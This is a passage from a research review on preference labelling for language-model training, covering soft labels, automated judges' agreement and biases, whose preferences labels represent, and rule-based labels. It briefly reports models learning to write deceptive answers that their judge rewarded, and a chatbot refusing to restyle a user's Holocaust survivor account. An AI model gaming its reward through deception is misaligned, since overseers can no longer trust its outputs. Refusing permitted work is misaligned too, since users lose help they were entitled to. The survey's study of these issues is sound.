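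The comparison with an earlier method for weak annotators is less informative because the two methods trained their annotators differently. On the combined Anthropic data, the earlier method's annotator matched human labels 52% of the time, compared with 64% for the new one, so a model trained on the new annotator's labels should do better with or without weights.

Afzali and colleagues ran each setting once, and the standard deviation across three parts of the test set was mostly between 1 and 5 points. They also report two scores, 64.4% and 71.5%, for the same OPT models trained on human labels from the combined Anthropic data, so a change of set-up can matter more than the choice of labels. The measure is also flawed because, before DPO, each model was trained to imitate the responses its own labeller had chosen, so models may have been compared against different starting versions. In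 a direct comparison, however, the reward model scored the confidence-weighted Qwen model's response higher than the human-trained model's on more than half of the prompts in all four datasets. GPT-4's judgements also favoured confidence weighting on average.

The annotator's confidence was useful only on responses similar to those it had learned from. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote new responses during training that differed from these. Gold reward accuracy on the Anthropic data was 55.1% when the small annotator labelled them, even with weighting by its confidence, and 85.3% when a dedicated reward model did.

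### Why finer grades should help

Liu and colleagues' proof that finer grades limit overfitting relies on those grades being less noisy. In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer A, and a form with a tie option gets 60% "A" and 40% ties. A hard label from one random person has a variance of 0.16, while a label from the form has the same average but a variance of 0.06. If each label were the true share, 80%, the variance would be zero.

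The hard label is the three-level label with extra noise. Settling each tie with a coin toss makes the result A 80% of the time again. The proof holds only if the average label stays the same when the form changes. This fails if, for instance, people who would otherwise have picked B use the tie option more readily than those who would have picked A.

To test the theory, Liu and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter reward model assign a "true" probability to each pair in a public dataset. They randomly drew labels with two, three or five levels from those probabilities, and trained small reward models on each kind of label five times. A Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7% with two levels, 80.2% with three, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. A Gemma model scored 82.4%, 85.8%, 85.8% and 87.0%. Most of the improvement came from adding a third level, the tie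 option. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy was between 93% and 94% with every kind of label.

In a second experiment, which came closer to a null result, the researchers kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the proportion of ties. The Llama model scored 76.6% on RewardBench without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% when a quarter, half or three-quarters of the pairs were ties. The Gemma model gained 1.7 points when a quarter of the pairs were ties and lost slightly when more were. Ties brought no consistent benefit on this test, but they did little harm even when they replaced most of the clear comparisons.

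A model generated the labels in both experiments. The first experiment was designed so that every scale had the same average, a condition human raters may not meet.

### Trade-offs that choices cannot settle

All of this treats a soft label as a better estimate of which response people would choose. Whitfill and Slocum favor soft labels for a different reason. They argue that a developer needs to know how much better one response is than the other, which choices leave out. One of their two pairs involves a spelling error, and the other involves dangerous medical advice. Suppose one candidate model corrects the medical advice but keeps the spelling error, and another does the reverse. Each beats the current model on one pair and ties on the other, so the developer can't tell from choice labels which candidate is better.

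Collecting more choices of this kind wouldn't help. Suppose the medical correction is worth 100 and the spelling correction is worth 1. Swapping these values would change which candidate is better, but everyone would still prefer the corrected answer in each pair, so the choices would stay the same. A method that uses only these choices therefore can't identify the better candidate in both cases. It would also need information about how much each correction matters, which economists call cardinal information.

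Vote shares can't supply the missing information, since nearly everyone agrees on both of these pairs. Even where people disagree, they may simply have different tastes, with strong feelings on both sides. A developer could instead ask people to choose between the two models' complete sets of answers. That would settle the trade-off, but nobody can read thousands of answers before choosing.

The best loss therefore depends on what the soft label measures. Conservative DPO suits a vote share, because its target is the probability that a person picks A. For preference strength, weighting each pair makes more sense, because more important corrections should influence training more. But labelling scales compress large differences. If "slightly better" means 0.75 and "significantly better" means 0.95, as in Afsharrad and colleagues' example, the factor $2p-1$ gives weights of 0.5 and 0.9. The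 medical correction would then count less than twice as much as the spelling correction.

Meta dropped the margin from its reward model's loss, which suggests that the practical gain from human grades may be modest. However, using a margin is different from weighting each pair by how much the difference matters.

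## How closely do automated judges match people?

Developers usually check an automated judge by having people label some of the same pairs and measuring how often the judge makes the same choice, a rate called raw agreement. Raw agreement of 70% can be mediocre or the best possible, depending on how often people agree with each other.

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. Two people chosen at random both pick A 49% of the time ($0.7^2$) and both pick B 9% of the time ($0.3^2$), so they agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks A, the majority's choice, matches a random person 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. It exceeds the 58% agreement between people only because it never picks B. A judge that picked A in 70% of its runs would match a random person 58% of the time, even though its choices would split the same way people's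 do.

Most datasets mix easy pairs with divisive ones, which makes the ceiling harder to calculate. If two people agree on 75% of pairs on average, the ceiling is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if people are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 85% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

Lee and colleagues' judge matched the human label on 78% of the summary comparisons they tested from OpenAI's dataset, all of them pairs where the rater had been highly confident. They cite an estimate that people agreed on 73–77% of comparisons in the dataset. People would probably have agreed more often on the high-confidence pairs, so these figures don't establish that the judge performs at human level.

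Raw agreement also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. Two labellers who each pick the first response 90% of the time, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller picks each side. The two careless labellers have a kappa of zero.

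Banerjee and colleagues checked gpt-oss-20b against two people on 50 comparisons per task, and they report both measures. The last row compares gpt-oss-20b with a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, on a much larger sample. Kappa is in brackets.

| Labellers | Conversation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second person and judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
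| Judge and second judge | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

On conversation, the two judges had the highest raw agreement but a lower kappa than the two people. The judges' kappa of 0.44 at 84% agreement implies that they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance. This would happen if both judges favoured the same side, such as the trained model's response, about 83% of the time.

With 50 comparisons, each figure involving a person has a margin of error of 11 to 14 percentage points. The judge may therefore match each person as closely as the people match each other, or noticeably less closely. The second judge is also a weak check on shared preferences, because it comes from the same family as Qwen-3-32B, the model that labelled the training pairs.

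### A statistical test for replacing raters

No particular level of agreement shows that a judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items, each labelled by several people.

The test leaves out one person at a time, then compares that person's labels and the judge's labels with those of everyone else. Suppose two raters pick the short answer about the necklace and a third picks the long one. With the third rater left out, a judge that picked the short answer wins that item. If the judge and the third rater had given the same label, both would have received credit.

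The judge beats a rater if its share of credited items is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much money and effort the judge saves, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. The judge passes if it beats at least half the raters.

The study tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. Nearly all the models passed on four of the datasets, including one about sentiment in restaurant reviews. None passed on MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference labelling, in which experts compared chatbot conversations. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority choice 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. A developer who looked only at raw agreement might have concluded that GPT-4o could replace an expert.

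The result depends heavily on the allowance. Almost every model passed on almost every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. Experts get the largest allowance because they cost the most, so a judge can replace them on weaker evidence than it would need to replace a crowd worker. That is hard to justify if mistakes on expert tasks are more serious.

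Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when labels are simple choices, the ideal judge under their test predicts the majority vote. A judge could therefore get a perfect score while its labels leave out every minority preference. When labels are numerical scores and the test uses squared error, the ideal judge predicts the average score. If choices are coded 0 and 1, that average is the share of votes for the option coded 1.

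### Less accurate reward models, equally good results

A judge's agreement with people is also an unreliable guide to how well its labels train a model. Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on human choices held out from training. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the preferred response 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. The gap was wider for helpful dialogue (76.0% against 67.8%) and narrower for harmless dialogue (72.1% against 69.7%).

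Yet the models trained with these reward models did about equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue, and those trained using AI labels did better on harmlessness. This may be partly because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model can score well on such a test by learning those raters' habits, which may not help when other people evaluate the finished model.

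The same thing happened when Lee and colleagues compared two sets of AI labels. A reward model trained on labels from a short prompt was 77.9% accurate, while one trained on labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning was 74.2% accurate. People preferred summaries from the model that had been trained by reinforcement learning with the less accurate reward model.

Even a poor judge produced useful labels. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with human raters on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Models trained on the smallest judge's labels beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest judge's labels, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. After a correction for length, both figures were 59%. A reward model can average out random errors over thousands of pairs, so a noisy judge may do less damage than its agreement rate suggests.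 It can't average out consistent errors, so it's important to know where judges and people differ systematically.

### Position and length

Position bias is the easiest to measure, because swapping the two responses shouldn't change the winner. The smallest PaLM 2 judge picked the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, compared with 21% for the next size up and 18% for the largest. When the largest model did this, it picked the first position 94% of the time, while the two smaller models nearly always picked the second.

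Length bias is harder to pin down because people may have it too. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, measured judges against people's actual preferences instead of an ideal of neutrality. Their statistical model is

$$z_{\text{judge}} = b\,z_{\text{human}} + c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \cdots$$

where $z_{\text{human}}$ is how strongly people tend to favour one response, $z_{\text{judge}}$ is the same for the judge, and each $x$ is a feature such as the difference in length. A coefficient $c$ of zero means that the feature affects the judge only as much as it affects people.

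They applied the model to six judges and a sample of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. All six favoured shorter answers than people did. The length coefficient for GPT-4.1 was −0.54 per standard deviation. If people were evenly split between two answers and one was longer by one standard deviation, GPT-4.1 would give the longer one a probability of about 37%, ignoring ties. GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, had a coefficient of −2.05. The judges also gave less credit than people for creative and engaging answers, and more for bold text.

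This contradicts the usual claim that judges are biased towards long answers, which is why AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. They suggest that their results differ from earlier work because it compared whole systems' average results, while they looked at individual answers. However, they didn't vary the features experimentally, so length could be a proxy for something else that people value.

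Hou and colleagues' study of citations helps explain how both claims can be right. They compared people with four open models acting as judges, using two datasets of answers to scientific questions. In SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons, length had no significant effect on people's choices, but three of the judges strongly favoured longer answers. In ResearchQA, with 169 comparisons, an extra standard deviation of length made people 21.4 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, but made the same three judges only 5.9 to 11.2 points more likely to choose it.

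The same judges give length more weight than people do on SciArena and less on ResearchQA, so a fixed length penalty would bring them closer to people on SciArena and push them further away on ResearchQA. ResearchQA is small and compares only two models' answers, but in general a length correction needs human labels from the kind of pairs it will be used on.

The fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, had no significant preference for length on either dataset. It was the only one of the four trained specifically as a judge.

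### A judge's own work

An automated judge may favour answers that resemble what it would have written. To show that this is bias rather than good judgement, a researcher needs independent evidence that the answer it rejected was better. The bias would do most harm when one model both writes and labels responses, or when a developer pairs human answers with model answers.

Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem. The six judges in the Chatbot Arena analysis differed from people's judgments in similar ways, and Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that similar training data and methods may be the reason. A judge from another company could therefore still favour a style that most models share and people care less about.

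### Surface cues

A citation makes an answer look reliable whether or not the source supports it. People in both of Hou and colleagues' datasets could open the sources, while the automated judges saw only the text. In SciArena, citing a wider spread of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judges. Having more citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points with people and by 12.8 with Skywork-Critic, but had no significant effect with two of the other judges.

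In ResearchQA, people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. The penalty was 10.1 points for each additional standard deviation of mismatches, and the automated judges showed no comparable penalty.

Hou and colleagues then altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, but not the answer itself. Giving the references false years or shuffling the words in their titles made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Reassigning the web links to the wrong titles reduced the likelihood by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. This suggests that the judges respond more to how a reference looks than to whether it leads to the right paper, although they could not follow links.

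Giving references random past years hurt an answer more than giving them future years did, perhaps because the past years made the references seem out of date. A judge that was checking for errors should have reacted more strongly to the future years, which are impossible.

### Training a judge to predict vote shares

Agreement measures how often a judge picks the right winner, but a developer who trains on soft labels also needs good probabilities. A judge is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities and average the gap between the predicted and actual rates. Calibration isn't enough by itself, because a judge that answers 50% for every pair, with the two responses in random order, is perfectly calibrated but useless. Squared error, the average squared difference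 between the judge's probability and the vote share, is high for such a judge when most raters prefer the same response.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write the probability that response B would win. They compared two methods, each with about 50,000 labels.

The first method is supervised training on vote shares. It used 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, and the model learned to write the share of the ten that favoured B. The second is reinforcement learning on single votes, with one label for each of 50,000 pairs. If the model writes probability $p$ and the vote is $y$ (1 for B, 0 for A), the reward is

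$$R = 1 - (p-y)^2$$

This means the model earns the highest average reward by predicting the share of voters who prefer B, even though it never receives that share. If 70% of voters prefer B, an answer of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while 1 earns 0.70 and 0.5 earns 0.75.

The table compares both methods with the original models' token probabilities. The rescaled version divides the log-odds by a single constant fitted on labelled pairs. With a constant of 2, for example, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81. Rescaling leaves the winners essentially unchanged.

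| Judge | Squared error | Calibration error | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 0.116 | 0.129 | 80.7% |
| Gemma, rescaled | 0.084 | 0.083 | 80.7% |
| Gemma, supervised | 0.097 | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Gemma, reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 0.088 | 87.1% |
| Qwen, original | 0.178 | 0.210 | 73.8% |
| Qwen, rescaled | 0.117 | 0.153 | 74.0% |
| Qwen, supervised | 0.114 | 0.134 | 82.6% |
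| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 0.102 | 85.8% |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest squared error and the highest agreement for both models. For Gemma, though, simple rescaling achieved most of the reduction in squared error and gave slightly better calibration. Qwen, which started out worse, benefited much more from the extra training.

Training also reduced position bias. After reinforcement learning, Qwen picked the same response in both orders for 90% of pairs, up from 65%, and Gemma for 89%, up from 80%. The training data included every pair in both orders, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

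Li and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget is better spent on many single labels than on fewer vote shares. This fits the earlier argument that a random vote is noisy but unbiased. However, they changed the training method along with the labels, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The bigger limitation is that the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labelled each pair while playing randomly chosen personas. The experiment shows that a small judge can learn the spread of another model's answers, but that spread may not resemble disagreement among people. Training on human votes instead would require 50,000 of them, which would cost about $33,500 at $0.67 each.

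One test did use human labels, from three experts per pair in the PandaLM dataset. The Gemma judge trained with reinforcement learning matched the experts' majority on 73.2% of pairs, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. They were nearly equal on the F1 score (0.622 and 0.618), which also reflects how well a judge handles each kind of verdict. Neither measure shows whether a judge's probabilities match human vote shares.

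Smaller corrections need far fewer labels. Maia Polo and colleagues used between 20 and 320 human labels to fit a version of their model without length or other features, and it consistently improved the judges' accuracy and calibration on new examples. At $0.67 each, 320 labels would cost about $214. This kind of correction can make a judge less overconfident, but it can't add knowledge the judge lacks.

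### Judging research proposals

That limit is clearest on questions where experts rely on years of experience. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share experienced AI safety researchers' views on which research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements, then revised their scores. The test includes 92 pairs, chosen partly because the researchers reported strong confidence in their judgements.

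Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, that figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is clearly below the human estimate but barely distinguishable from guessing. The selection favours pairs with relatively clear answers, and researchers would probably agree less often on the pairs left out.

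TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, but the proposals the researchers favoured might not lead to the best results. A developer who wants labels that reflect those preferences still has to ask the researchers.

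## Whose preferences do the labels represent?

Groups of users can want different responses to the same message. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) illustrates this with a chatbot user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers comfort through the user's faith, and the other says that healing takes time. Suppose a rater picks the secular response. That label is right for a user who isn't religious and wrong for one who is. For a whole country, it is right only in the sense that most people there might agree with it. If a church runs the chatbot and has instructed it to offer religious comfort, the label is wrong regardless of what the public prefers.

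A developer who doesn't decide whose preferences the labels should represent ends up with those of whoever labelled the data. For its 2022 dataset, Anthropic largely let crowd workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. OpenAI chose its labellers partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, so its labels were probably closer to its own staff's views. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) cites both policies in its study of how much freedom labellers have.

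### Who the raters are, and what they can choose

Most preference datasets contain little information about the people who gave the labels. To fill this gap, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants chose their own topics, although the instructions steered some conversations towards values or controversy. They rated answers on a sliding scale, with no guidelines about what makes an answer good. Each rating is linked to a profile of the participant's age, religion, country and stated values.

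The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. In the US, groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but suited non-white participants worse. Even the most popular model left many people dissatisfied, as US participants who saw its answer next to three others preferred it only 45% of the time. PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so they don't represent the world's population.

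Recruiting by age, gender or country captures only part of the disagreement among raters. In PRISM, people who asked almost the same question still liked different answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a 2026 study of model behaviour, asked ten people per scenario which of two actions was better. Raters in every recorded demographic group favoured actions showing a particular trait at similar rates, but people within a group can disagree even when the group averages are the same.

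Representative raters also need varied responses to choose between. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between responses written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the answers. Nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, which covered only 41% of people's preferences.

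When the researchers sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. With the usual method, a rater who wanted the religious response to grief often couldn't have chosen it, so hiring more religious raters wouldn't have helped much. The researchers used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

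### Two groups and one reward model

Developers usually pool everyone's labels and train one reward model on them, without any information about who chose what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and prefer an answer that doesn't mention the grant, while the other 20% prefer one that does. The reward model will score the answer without the grant 1.39 higher. The gap would be the same even if the grant determined whether the poorer students could afford college.

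With more than two answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is its size, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any response any score, so real reward models only approximate the result.

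Suppose now that 60% of students are from high-income families and the chatbot has three possible answers.

| Answer | High-income students (60%) | Low-income students (40%) | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips only | First choice | Last choice | 0.57 |
| Essay tips and a note on the grant | Second choice | First choice | 0.63 |
| The grant only | Last choice | Second choice | 0.30 |

The mixed answer wins, although 60% of students prefer the tips alone. If the dataset had no grant-only answer, the tips would win by 0.55 to 0.45. The model's learned preference between the tips and the mixed answer therefore depends on whether the dataset includes a third answer that is nobody's first choice.

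Under Borda count, raters can also gain by misreporting their rankings. If the high-income students falsely ranked the mixed answer last, its count would fall to 0.43 and the tips-only answer would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might.

### Keeping disagreement in the reward

If a developer knows which group each rater belongs to, it can train a separate model for each group. *PALMs* (2026) describes training one model per country on the Community Alignment data. This separates French preferences from Brazilian ones, but each national model still pools the preferences of religious and secular people in that country.

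Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the groups. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that some people love and others hate should get a large $\sigma$.

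The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers, a standard reward model preferred the dangerous answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new model predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. When the researchers ranked answers by their average predicted score, this version preferred the dangerous answer 32.1% of the time. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The improvement therefore came from ranking answers by the low end of the distribution. This method lets a dissatisfied minority nearly veto an answer, which makes more sense for judging safety than for judging taste.

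Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimate disagreement with a language model. They asked Llama 3 70B for ten verdicts on each pair and turned the split into a margin like the one Meta used for Llama 2. If $k$ of the ten verdicts favour the first response,

$$m = \frac{|k-5|}{5}$$

A 5–5 split gives a margin of 0, a 7–3 split gives 0.4, and a unanimous verdict gives 1. Training therefore pushes scores furthest apart when the verdicts agree. On pairs from PRISM, using these margins raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and estimated human preferences from 0.472 to 0.658. On the datasets used in training, the correlation barely changed, from 0.734 to 0.749.

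The PRISM result comes from only 25 pairs, and the human preferences were three annotators' guesses at how ten people would vote. The formula also takes the size of the margin from the synthetic verdicts but its direction from the original human label. Oddly, this means that if all ten verdicts contradict the rater, the method pushes hardest towards the rater's choice.

Newer datasets make it easier to use real votes. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 sets of responses in Community Alignment, and NVIDIA has released the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

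OpenAI has also tried collecting people's reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each prompt, rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and add their own. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary, while another was to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset includes both, but a shorter version, which keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, omits them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

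### Labels from written principles

A developer can also write down its preferences and have a model apply them. Anthropic introduced this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Lambert describes two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against one of a list of written principles (the constitution), and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developer fine-tunes the model on the final versions. In the second, a judge sees two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits the principles. Those choices become the preference labels for the usual reinforcement learning.

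According to Anthropic, as quoted by Buyl and colleagues, the judge uses one randomly drawn principle at a time. Suppose three principles favour refusing a request and one favours answering it. If the judge follows whichever principle it draws, it will choose refusal about three times in four. Subjects covered by more principles therefore have more influence on the labels, whether or not the constitution's writers intended it.

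OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a long public document with general principles, specific rules, worked examples and a chain of command for settling conflicts. OpenAI (2025) says it trains its models to follow the document but that its released models don't yet fully reflect it.

A judge may need more specific guidance than a document like OpenAI's Model Spec provides. When OpenAI tests whether models comply with the Model Spec, it gives its grading model a short rubric for each prompt. Under one rubric, for example, only a single haiku counts as compliant. In theory the Model Spec should be enough, but the rubrics made grading more accurate.

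Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training. Lambert gives the example of a request for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and looser principles, such as engaging language. A language model often writes the rubric too, so someone has to check that the rubric has the right criteria as well as that the labels follow it.

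### Do judges read the same rules alike?

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the full Model Spec and 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42.

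Many disagreements came from different readings of the Model Spec. In one case, a user asked a chatbot to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the chatbot refused. Gemini approved the refusal because the Model Spec lets an assistant push back like a conscientious employee. Claude called it a violation because the Model Spec allows an assistant to transform text the user supplies. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every preference label involves this kind of interpretation, since principles such as "avoid harm" don't specify how to weigh them against other principles.

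The researchers had designed their prompts to force conflicts between values, so judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests. They also agree more on narrow criteria. *GIM* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.816 between pairs of judges on rubric items. Agreement was highest on quantitative reasoning and lower on subjective categories. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), three judges gave identical scores 81% of the time on one set of criteria, but their kappa was only 0.26, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale.

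Judges may agree on whether responses comply and still have no basis for preferring one to another. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to build a gun from household items. Some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered nothing, but the judges passed every response. A developer who wanted to reward the more helpful refusals would need another rule.

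### When the rules don't pick a winner

Suppose a rubric lists completeness and brevity as criteria. Unless it ranks the two, it doesn't determine whether a complete but long response is better than a short but incomplete one.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested what judges do in such cases by showing GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. The model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption that settled the conflict. When instructed to declare no winner unless one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, it never picked a winner. The researchers changed the output format at the same time, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop.

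Six smaller models did worse. Pan and colleagues gave them the exact result for each criterion and told them not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted, but the models picked one in 9% to 81% of cases. Whenever a model chose the same response in both presentation orders, that response had won more criteria, even though the instructions banned deciding by majority.

How often this matters depends on the rules and the data. Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two safety datasets and found that the principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of response pairs. In many other pairs, the principles all favoured the same response or favoured neither. When every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, human raters chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University. The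 principles came from a separate project, and GPT-4o decided which response each one favoured, so these raters weren't necessarily breaking any rules.

### Do a judge's leanings reach the trained model?

A label reflects the judge's own leanings most clearly when the judge makes a choice that the rules leave open. Those leanings can also affect how strictly a judge applies a clear rule. *SpecEval* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest. When applying its own company's rules, each also scored its own answers slightly higher than other judges did. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that using AI labels moves decisions about a model's values from the people who supply data to the judge and whoever writes its prompt.

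The best way to test whether these leanings reach the trained model would be to have several judges apply the same rules, train a copy of one model on each judge's labels, and compare the copies. Buyl and colleagues come closest to this test, but they started with human labels. They estimated how raters prioritised conflicting principles, then checked whether models trained on the labels had the same priorities. Reward models could match the raters closely, but language models trained against those reward models did not reliably do so.

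On the Anthropic data, Mistral 7B contradicted unanimous principles 8.0% of the time before reinforcement learning and 9.1% afterwards, so training hardly changed its judgements. But the researchers measured this only by asking the model to compare responses, and training may have changed its own writing more than its judgements of responses.

There is stronger evidence that models learn whatever a judge rewards. In the experiments at Meta and Yale, models trained against judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b learned to write deceptive answers that gpt-oss-120b itself scored highly. It is less clear whether judges pass on subtler values in the same way. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that, when principles conflicted, Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Those differences could come from the judges used in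 training, or from each company's rules, human labels or other data.

### What rules and human choices each capture

People can read a written rule, object to it and change it. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. Respondents mostly agreed with the Spec, and some of the disagreements led to changes, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing the company's rules gives people something concrete to question and improve. It is much harder to dispute a hundred thousand preference labels that come without explanations, even if they are all published.

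But people don't always know in advance what they will want. Before PRISM participants talked to any models, they rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity were to them. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing answers. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topics or the models may explain part of the difference. Similarly, scores based on the criteria that people wrote for OpenAI matched the crowd's overall ordering of two responses about 75% of the time, but predicted an individual's choice only slightly more than 60% of the time.

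Pan and colleagues found another kind of disagreement that written rules can't remove. In MultiPref, raters judged which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and then which was better overall. For 2,707 comparisons, the researchers predicted that a response would win if it was at least as good on all three qualities and better on at least one. The prediction contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that rater's own judgements of the qualities, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average judgements of the other three raters. Even a rule that everyone accepts can therefore produce different labels, because people disagree about which answer is more truthful or helpful.

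## How can human and automated labels be combined?

Human labels are expensive, and automated labels reflect the judge's biases. The simplest way to combine them is to put both in one training set, but the two studies that tried this found no clear benefit. Methods that use human labels more selectively seem to get better results.

### Pooling both sources

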